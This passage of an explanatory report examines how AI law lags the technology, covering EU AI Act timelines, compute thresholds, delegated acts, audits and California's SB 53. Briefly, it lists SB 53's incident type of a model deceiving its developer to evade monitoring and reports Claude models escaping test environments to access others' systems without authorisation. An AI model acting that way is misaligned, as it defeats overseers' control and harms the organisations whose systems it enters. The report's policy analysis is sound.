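| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 265 | 1 January 2026 | 94 | Yes |
| Colorado's AI law | 10 April 2024 | 37 | 1 February 2026 | 625 | No |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 21 April 2021 | 1,149 | 2 August 2026 | 780 | No |
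| EU Regulation 2026/1744, postponement | 19 November 2025 | 231 | 27 July 2026 | 19 | Yes |

The two laws that missed their dates had by far the longest preparation periods. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a link is plausible, because a long period usually means that much of the groundwork remains to be done and gives opponents time to press for changes.

The EU used its ordinary legislative procedure for both of its laws, but one took 1,149 days and the other 231. The faster law moved dates in an existing statute, which is much easier than writing one, and the approaching deadline of 2 August 2026 put pressure on the negotiators. Even so, the comparison suggests that the procedure alone does not make EU laws take years.

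### How the start and end dates change the answer

The EU's rule on hiring tools shows how much the measured delay can depend on the dates chosen. The count could start with ChatGPT's release, but concern about hiring tools is older. On 10 October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The table gives the number of full months from four possible start dates to three possible end dates.

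| Start | Act in force, August 2024 | Original application date, August 2026 | Postponed application date, December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on Amazon's tool, October 2018 | 69 | 93 | 109 |
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | 39 | 63 | 79 |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | 20 | 44 | 60 |
| Act in force, August 2024 | 0 | 24 | 40 |

The EU can truthfully be described as quick or slow, depending on which dates are compared. Its law was in force 20 months after ChatGPT's release, but applicants will have waited more than nine years since the Amazon report.

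For this rule, the Amazon report is a better starting point than ChatGPT's release. The Commission had already put recruitment software on its high-risk list in 2021, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted the rule. ChatGPT's release makes more sense as the starting point for the duties on general-purpose models, although OpenAI had been selling developers access to GPT-3, an earlier large language model, since June 2020. Counting from then adds more than two years.

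The end dates raise a similar difficulty, because none of them reaches enforcement.

### A simulation based on one law

*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* uses its figure of 610 days in a simulation called SIAM. The simulation asks whether governments reduce the burden of lag more by starting earlier or by putting a law into effect faster. It represents the spread of the technology and the coverage of the law as two S-shaped curves, both rising from 0 to 1:

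- technology: S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.386(t − 1)))
- law: I(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−n(t − m))), where m = L + D/2 and n = 2 ln 9 / D

Time *t* is in years since ChatGPT's release. The number 1.386 comes from assuming that the computing power used in training doubles every six months. *L* is the time until the law enters into force, 1.67 years for the AI Act. *D* is the time the law's coverage takes to grow from 10% to 90%, set at two years. The midpoint of the law's curve, *m*, is therefore 1.67 + 1 = 2.67 years. The "social burden" is the area between the curves while the technology is ahead.

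Cutting a year from *L* reduces this burden by 64.2%, compared with 30.3% for cutting a year from *D*. The article concludes that starting early matters about twice as much as rolling the law out quickly.

That ratio follows from how the model defines the midpoint. Cutting *L* by a year moves the law's curve a full year earlier, but cutting *D* by a year moves it only half a year earlier. The area between two such curves is roughly the distance between their midpoints, so cutting *L* must save about twice as much as cutting *D*. The calculation uses no data on harm or on how well any law worked. The article presents the percentages as illustrations of a trend rather than predictions.

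The article is also inconsistent about *L*, which it describes as the start of legislative discussions but measures to the date of entry into force. The EU's discussions began before ChatGPT existed, so by the article's description *L* would be negative, and the EU would already have followed the article's advice.

The two-year rollout no longer applies to the high-risk rules because of the postponement. If *D* runs from August 2024 to December 2027, it is about 3.3 years. The same equations then give a burden of about 2.2, roughly 45% more than the original 1.5.

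### How old the evidence is when it appears

If officials rely on academic tests to notice changes in AI, their information may already be out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), first posted in May and revised in September, measures how far the models in such tests trail the best ones available.

One study searched a database of scholarly work for papers on language models and found 112,303 candidates. Of these, 18,574 tested at least one named model on an applied task, such as a medical or legal one. The study compared the models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score and sets OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, it subtracted the score of the best model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

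The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, and it grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or an earlier model.

This result also depends on the assumed test dates. Most papers do not say when they tested their models, so the study generally assumes 180 days before publication. The median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that state a date and use a model with a score. Researchers who report their dates may also choose models more carefully, so the smaller gap is not a reliable measure of how much the assumption inflates the main figure.

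The gap is in index points, which do not convert directly into months. Gringras and Salahshoor did not examine whether lawmakers read these papers, but they estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular model tested. An official who reads only such an abstract could mistake an old model's weakness for a limit of current ones.

### What 684 federal documents show

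*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined which risks and sectors US federal policy addresses. It used 684 documents on AI, enacted or proposed, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rated how thoroughly each document covered 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. The paper compared these ratings with a survey in which 272 experts judged how vulnerable each sector was to each risk.

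The basic measure converts experts' rating of a sector's vulnerability to a risk to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracts the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. For example, experts rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to fraud and scams, the top rating, which converts to 1. Only 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance, so the result is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A second version also accounts for how detailed the coverage is. Finance and health care had the largest mismatches.

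For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described governance measures in detail. Only nine documents mentioned risks from interactions between AI systems. By contrast, many federal drafters had evidently noticed the risk of governance failure, a category that includes rules falling behind AI. This risk appeared in 267 documents, and 107 of those covered it in detail.

The measure ranks sectors better than it shows the size of a gap. Hung and colleagues point out that the method itself makes most differences positive, because experts rate most sectors as fairly vulnerable and few documents cover many sectors at once. They also count a narrow bill and a major executive order as one document each.

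The study reports that some enacted measures took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, and that one took 664 days. That one is a section on a hydrology fellowship in a flood-forecasting act, which mentions AI as a possible research priority, so it is weak evidence of how long AI regulation takes. The next two examples are training for government purchasing staff, which took 445 days, and measures against human trafficking, which took 435. The study gives all three as examples in its discussion and reports no average for enacted laws.

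Bills that never passed have no enactment date, so any measure of time to enactment leaves them out. This makes Congress seem faster than it is, though quoting the slowest enacted laws has the opposite effect.

Hung and colleagues contrast these delays with the interval of less than 100 days between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Many new versions need no new rule, however, and no legislature could keep up if the delay were measured afresh from each release.

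### Laws that were already in force

The study's database mostly leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. This matters most in finance and health care, the two sectors with the largest mismatches, because both are heavily regulated. Only 93 of the 684 documents mention finance, but a bank that uses a model to approve loans must still obey general lending law. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and treat their results as a guide to where to investigate further.

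Timelines that include only AI-specific laws exaggerate the lag. On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It acted under the EU's general data protection law, which had applied since 2018. The European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models began 1,341 days after ChatGPT's release.

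General law closes only part of the gap. The Italian order concerned privacy and the protection of children, but data protection law does little to address, for example, a model that helps someone build a weapon. Existing law partly covers hiring. EU directives from 2000 prohibit discrimination in recruitment on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion and age, so rejected applicants already have a right to equal treatment. From December 2027, the high-risk rules will add duties to test and document hiring tools, which could give applicants evidence to enforce that right.

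## How lawmakers write rules for a technology that keeps changing

The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, so it cannot pass a new law whenever the models change. Lawmakers try to write laws that stay current without another full vote. They can choose broad wording, let an agency change the details, set dates for review, or leave some of the details to standards bodies and companies.

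### Broad words and exact numbers

A broad principle can cover inventions that nobody foresaw, but companies may not know whether it applies to them. A precise rule is easier to follow but goes out of date sooner. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model broadly, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition could cover kinds of models that do not exist yet, but developers cannot tell from it how much generality counts as significant.

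The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written description. An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model that exceeds this threshold is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold also counts as general-purpose because it can do a wide range of tasks.

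The Commission set the threshold at 10^23 operations because training a model with a billion parameters, or weights, takes roughly that many. But the number of parameters is only loosely related to the number of operations. In the Commission's own examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, while one with 600 million is above it at 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

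The guidelines address much of the complaint that the definition is vague. But they are not binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also amend or withdraw the guidelines without a vote in Parliament, which makes the definition easy to keep current but gives developers who rely on the number somewhat less certainty.

### The computing threshold, worked through

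The AI Act uses the amount of computation in training to decide which general-purpose models carry the heaviest duties. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

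For many large language models, a simple formula gives the approximate total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four more to calculate how to adjust its weights. The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of them, so using their full parameter count would overstate the total.

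A model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters reaches the EU's threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens (10^25 / (6 × 10^11)) and California's at about 167 trillion. The table shows how the EU total changes with the developer's training method.

| Model | Calculation | Operations | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 | No |
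| 100 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of them selected from 10 trillion that a model of the same size wrote | 9 × 10^24 + (2 × 10^11 × 10^13) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 20 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens to imitate the 20-trillion-token model | (6 × 2 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13) + (2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13) | 4.8 × 10^24 | No |

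The third row follows from the Commission's rule on synthetic data. If a developer uses a model to write training text and does not make that text public, the computation used to write it counts, even for text the developer threw away. The last row is an example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Even including the computation used to produce those outputs, the total stays under half the limit, because the guidelines leave out the 1.2 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model. They also leave out safety testing and failed experiments.

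A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed used. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 chips running at half their peak speed would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

A developer may use any method that it believes gives an estimate accurate to within 30%. For the model in the first row, the true figure could then be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and it may learn this before training starts.

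### Why computing at the time of use weakens the measure

The threshold counts only the computing that goes into a model before its release. But a model can also become more capable by using more computing on each question. It can, for example, write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose the best. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, name this extra computing as one reason the most advanced models have become much stronger.

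The 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10^16, a hundred times as much. The second answer may be far better, but the model's training total of 9 × 10^24 operations and its legal classification stay the same. A model below the legal threshold for training compute may therefore outperform one above it, and the vendor or user can often choose how long the model reasons.

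The Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. But a developer can estimate compute from the training plan, before there is a model to test. The threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. The duties still apply while the Commission decides, and the developer cannot use safety measures as an argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. In doing so, it may consider test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page.

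Designation could cover a strong model that reasons for a long time, but somebody has to notice the model first. Qiao and colleagues define frontier AI by its capabilities instead of using a computing threshold. The European Commission's research centre published six outside studies in 2025, including proposals to classify models by their capabilities or their reach (European Commission, 2025).

### Letting an agency change the law

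The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a rule that changes non-essential parts of a statute without the full legislative procedure. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces.

Pressure to raise the threshold had been growing. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission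 had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Two months earlier, an internal Commission note had listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

The Commission's power over the list of high-risk uses is narrower. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, it can add a use only within the areas the Act already lists, such as employment. It could add a new kind of software for managing staff, for example, but adding a new area would require a statute. According to the same page, Article 7 applies from December 2027, when the high-risk rules for hiring tools also start.

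The EU cannot add to the list of banned practices by delegated act, so it had to put its new ban on non-consensual intimate images in the 2026 regulation that postponed the high-risk rules.

That regulation also gave the Commission power to reduce duties, so delegation can weaken a law as well as keep it current. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the Commission must specify by August 2027 where AI in regulated products can be excused from some requirements because product law already protects people equally well.

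The usual objection to delegated acts is that unelected officials make decisions that belong to legislators. Tekla Emborg replies in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act before it takes effect, and can take the power back. This is a real check, though blocking an act takes more initiative than withholding a vote. Emborg also considers the worry that easily changed rules will deter investment, and answers that the EU and its members are putting billions of euros into AI. That is less convincing, because a company can receive a subsidy and still not know which rules it will face.

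California's legislators kept for themselves the power to update SB 53's definition of a large developer. An early version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General update it so that the law would remain "responsive to technological advancements", according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of this power among several changes meant to address opposition. Instead, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature each year. ARI, a US advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that relying on legislators for updates may work in California, which passes hundreds of bills a year, but not in Congress, where an update can take years even when most members agree on it.

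In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes writing future changes into the statute from the start, using triggers and sliding scales. If AI caused heavy job losses, for instance, extra unemployment support would begin automatically. Once models reached a set score on a test, developers could no longer train them on material about human psychological weaknesses. Companies would know in advance how the rules would change, but legislators would have to choose the right measure years ahead. The 10^25 threshold is a trigger of this kind, and people were calling it outdated within two years of the Act's entry into force. Skladany notes that legislators could always amend the triggers, which would take another vote.

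### Standards and codes of practice

Lawmakers can also leave technical detail to a standards body, as the AI Act does for its requirement that high-risk systems be accurate and robust. A standards committee can then revise a test method without a change to the law.

Leaving the detail to a standards committee has so far mostly moved the delay from the legislature to the committee, which has repeatedly missed its deadlines. But legislators would have needed the same scarce experts to write the detail themselves, and any errors would have been harder to correct. The Act also lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" if suitable standards fail to appear.

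For general-purpose models, the voluntary code of practice fills the gap. Independent experts prepared it with many interested parties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It came out much faster than the standards, in July 2025, three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply. The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged it adequate for demonstrating compliance. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

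The code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard because, as Marcelin points out, it creates no presumption of compliance. Updates also depend on the companies' agreement. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, will review the code at least every two years. It will then invite signatories to sign the new version, and they can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's FAQ. The code's chairs wanted a way to make emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases.

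This arrangement gives industry some influence over its own rules. If a demanding update would make large developers leave the code, the AI Office has a reason to keep it mild. Signatories also sit on a taskforce that discusses how to apply the code, although the AI Office chairs it. The main safeguard is that a company that leaves the code is still bound by the statute. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and impose fines.

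### Review dates and expiry dates

A review clause requires officials to revisit a law on a fixed date. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the EU AI Act requires the Commission to check every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need to change. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas and whether supervision works. It must report on the whole Act by August 2029, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

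The yearly check is already running. According to a Commission paper published by the Council of the EU, it applies even before the high-risk rules do. But a review requires the Commission only to report its findings, and four years is a long time in AI. The first report on the whole Act is due in 2029, almost seven years after ChatGPT's release. By then officials should have evidence of how the rules worked in practice, which is an advantage reviews have over faster methods.

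Under a sunset clause, a law lapses unless legislators renew it. The AI Act applies a mild version to the Commission's delegated powers, which last five years from August 2024 and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Stricter clauses do not always lead to a fresh decision either. In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A sunset clause can also remove a rule that was working well if legislators fail to agree in time.

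### Frameworks that companies write themselves

SB 53 leaves much of its content to the companies it regulates. A large frontier developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks and what it does about them. When a better test appears, the company can revise the framework without waiting for the legislature.

SB 53's design developed out of the failure of a more prescriptive bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this requirement technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. After vetoing the bill, Governor Newsom set up a working group of experts. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows, in which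 companies design and disclose their safety measures and public bodies check them.

The EU's code of practice contains a similar duty for the most advanced models. According to *Transparency, copyright, security*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, the developer notifies the AI Office of its framework and reassesses it at least every 12 months, or sooner if the developer has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

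A weakness of SB 53 is that a company can set itself an easy target and meet it. Skladany criticizes the voluntary safety pledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already made because they do not cover every developer, carry no penalties and let private companies decide what is safe enough. SB 53 largely fixes the first two problems for the companies it covers, since a developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine, but companies still decide what is safe enough. Publishing the frameworks helps somewhat, because outsiders can compare them and notice if one company promises much less than the others.

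ARI proposes that a federal law go further by letting agencies start formal standard-setting, turn the best practices in companies' commitments into minimum requirements, and enforce them. The companies' self-written frameworks would then serve as drafts for later rules.

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and checking under the law is less developed than disclosure. Singer and colleagues write that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models. They also treat basic questions as open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. New York and Illinois have nevertheless adopted similar legal frameworks.

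### Approving changes in advance

Software that keeps learning is a problem for any law that requires approval only once. Companies may put off improvements if each update needs a new approval, but if no update does, the product in use may soon have little in common with the one that was approved.

US medical-device law lets companies seek approval for future changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", which Congress wrote into the statute in December 2022. Suppose a company makes software that detects strokes on brain scans. When it applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining on scans from new hospitals. The plan also assesses the risks and explains how the company will test each change. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes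 without applying again. Any change outside the plan may still need a new application.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke shows that this term excludes changes the provider planned for in its first assessment. The vendor of a hiring tool could therefore include quarterly retraining, with a bias test each time, in the first assessment and not have to repeat the assessment every quarter.

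The FDA decides whether to approve a medical device company's plan, whereas the vendor of a hiring tool generally carries out the AI Act assessment itself. That vendor could write a plan so broad that almost nothing would count as a substantial modification. National authorities can challenge such a plan later, but only if they find out about it. The rule is untested because the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

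An advance plan also covers only changes that the vendor can foresee. If the hiring tool depends on another company's general-purpose model, that company may alter the model without telling the vendor. The Commission's guidelines do not require the model's developer to seek approval for such updates. They treat everything the developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of that model's life. The developer must keep its documentation up to date and, for models with systemic risk, assess the risks continuously.

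## What the law requires companies to disclose and have audited

Most of the AI laws in force in December 2026 impose transparency duties, which require companies to publish information or hand it over, whether or not anyone checks it. Only two of the laws described here already require companies to hire an outside auditor: the EU's Digital Services Act, for the largest online platforms, and New York City's Local Law 144, for hiring tools. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. Regulators in the EU and China can also examine models themselves.

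### EU duties for chatbots and models

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, covers what the public must be told. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. They had until 2 December to add the marks to systems already on the market in August. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, a realistic fake of a person, place or event, must disclose that it is artificial.

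The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly concern documentation. They have applied since August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 53, the developer must keep technical documentation covering the model's design, training, data origins and energy use. The AI Office receives this documentation only if it asks. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version.

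The public gets a summary of the training data. In the Commission's template, developers are to name their largest public datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of internet domains by the amount taken. A newspaper could learn from this list that a developer had copied its website, but not which articles.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act lets them carry out the evaluations themselves. The safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice, however, commits signatories to bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report,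 from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

### What EU authorities may examine

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand a general-purpose model's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If this information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

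These powers allow inspections but do not guarantee them. A developer can release a model that no outsider has tested, and the Commission decides afterwards whether to inspect it.

National authorities will generally supervise high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The rules for these systems apply from December 2027. Article 74 gives the authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to its training and testing data, as far as they need it for their work. They can see the source code only if it is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

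Source code may explain little about a hiring tool built on a language model. It contains the program that trains or runs the model but not the weights, which Article 74 does not mention. Annex VII of the Act lets certain independent testing bodies examine a trained model and its parameters as a last resort. But among the listed high-risk uses, that procedure covers only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and hiring vendors assess their own products. An authority might try to obtain the weights under its general powers over products, but a vendor that rents its model from a developer does not have them.

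### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the most detailed audit duty of the laws covered here. The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Each year these companies must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must also pay an independent firm to audit whether they comply with the law.

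Article 37 gives the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and requires the company to answer the auditor's questions. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the preceding 12 months. It cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. Each audit ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information.

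Under Article 40, independent researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. A national authority vets the researcher and passes the request to the platform. The platform can object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must then propose another way to provide suitable data. Fines under the Act reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

These rules clearly cover the algorithm that selects posts on a large social network. It is less clear whether they cover a chatbot, which must count as a platform or search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, but the audit duty starts only after the Commission designates a service.

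### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. Under the statute's text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. This definition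 would not cover a model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Their published safety frameworks must describe their approach to outside assessment, but the law does not require them to have any. If a company promises outside testing in its framework, it must carry it out, because breaking the framework is a violation.

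Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish reports and disclose incidents, but the statute sets no fine for failing to do so.

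SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Developers cannot punish employees who manage safety risks for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees may know things that a published report leaves out, but protecting them does not create a regular check on developers.

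### Which incidents companies must report

Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person is killed or injured as a result
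- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Many serious failures do not fit this list. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. The wording of SB 53 does not appear to require a report of such a break-in if it injures nobody, causes no catastrophe and involves no deception of the developer. Incident reports under the law will therefore contain little information about near misses.

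The public will not see individual reports either, because they are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats much of SB 53, including its computing and revenue thresholds and its definition of a critical safety incident. It differs in several ways that give the state more control. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or having enough facts to reasonably believe it did. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can consider adding disclosure requirements. In California, most such changes would need a new statute.

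Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement with the office, naming their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. They cannot operate a frontier model in New York without filing the statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. For other violations, the maximum penalty is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Like California, New York does not require an audit.

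Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue will need a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the significant addition to the earlier laws, which rely on developers' own disclosures.

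Latham & Watkins calls the Illinois audit a compliance audit, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models". The difference matters because an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test in its safety framework without judging whether those tests were good enough. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act regulates the auditor's access and how the company keeps and publishes the results.

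The Illinois audits will also need auditors whose competence others can judge. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the US campaign group Transparency Coalition, describes two California laws from 2026 that address this. SB 813 starts work on standards for independent auditors, and AB 1405 creates a state register and bars unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. As the group describes them, neither California law requires developers to commission audits.

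### New York City's bias audit

Local Law 144 has been enforceable since July 2023. It covers employers and employment agencies in New York City that use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion. The city's rules limit the law to tools whose output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor in the decision. The law may not apply if a recruiter gives the score the same weight as several other factors.

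An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the year before its use. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The required audit does not cover age or disability. The auditor uses data on past candidates, or test data if there are too few past candidates, and so can complete the calculation without access to the model.

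### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Mascellino, the accord describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
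- an external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them

On 3 December the White House announced deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to convene the board committee by the same day. An auditor hired on time may therefore have to wait a month for the standards it will check the controls against.

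Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Under the accord, their findings go to a committee of the company's own board, so outsiders may never read them. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement and has no penalty. SB 53 could give it some indirect force in California, because a large developer that falsely told the public that an outside auditor had checked its safeguards against catastrophic risk might be violating the law's ban on misleading statements.

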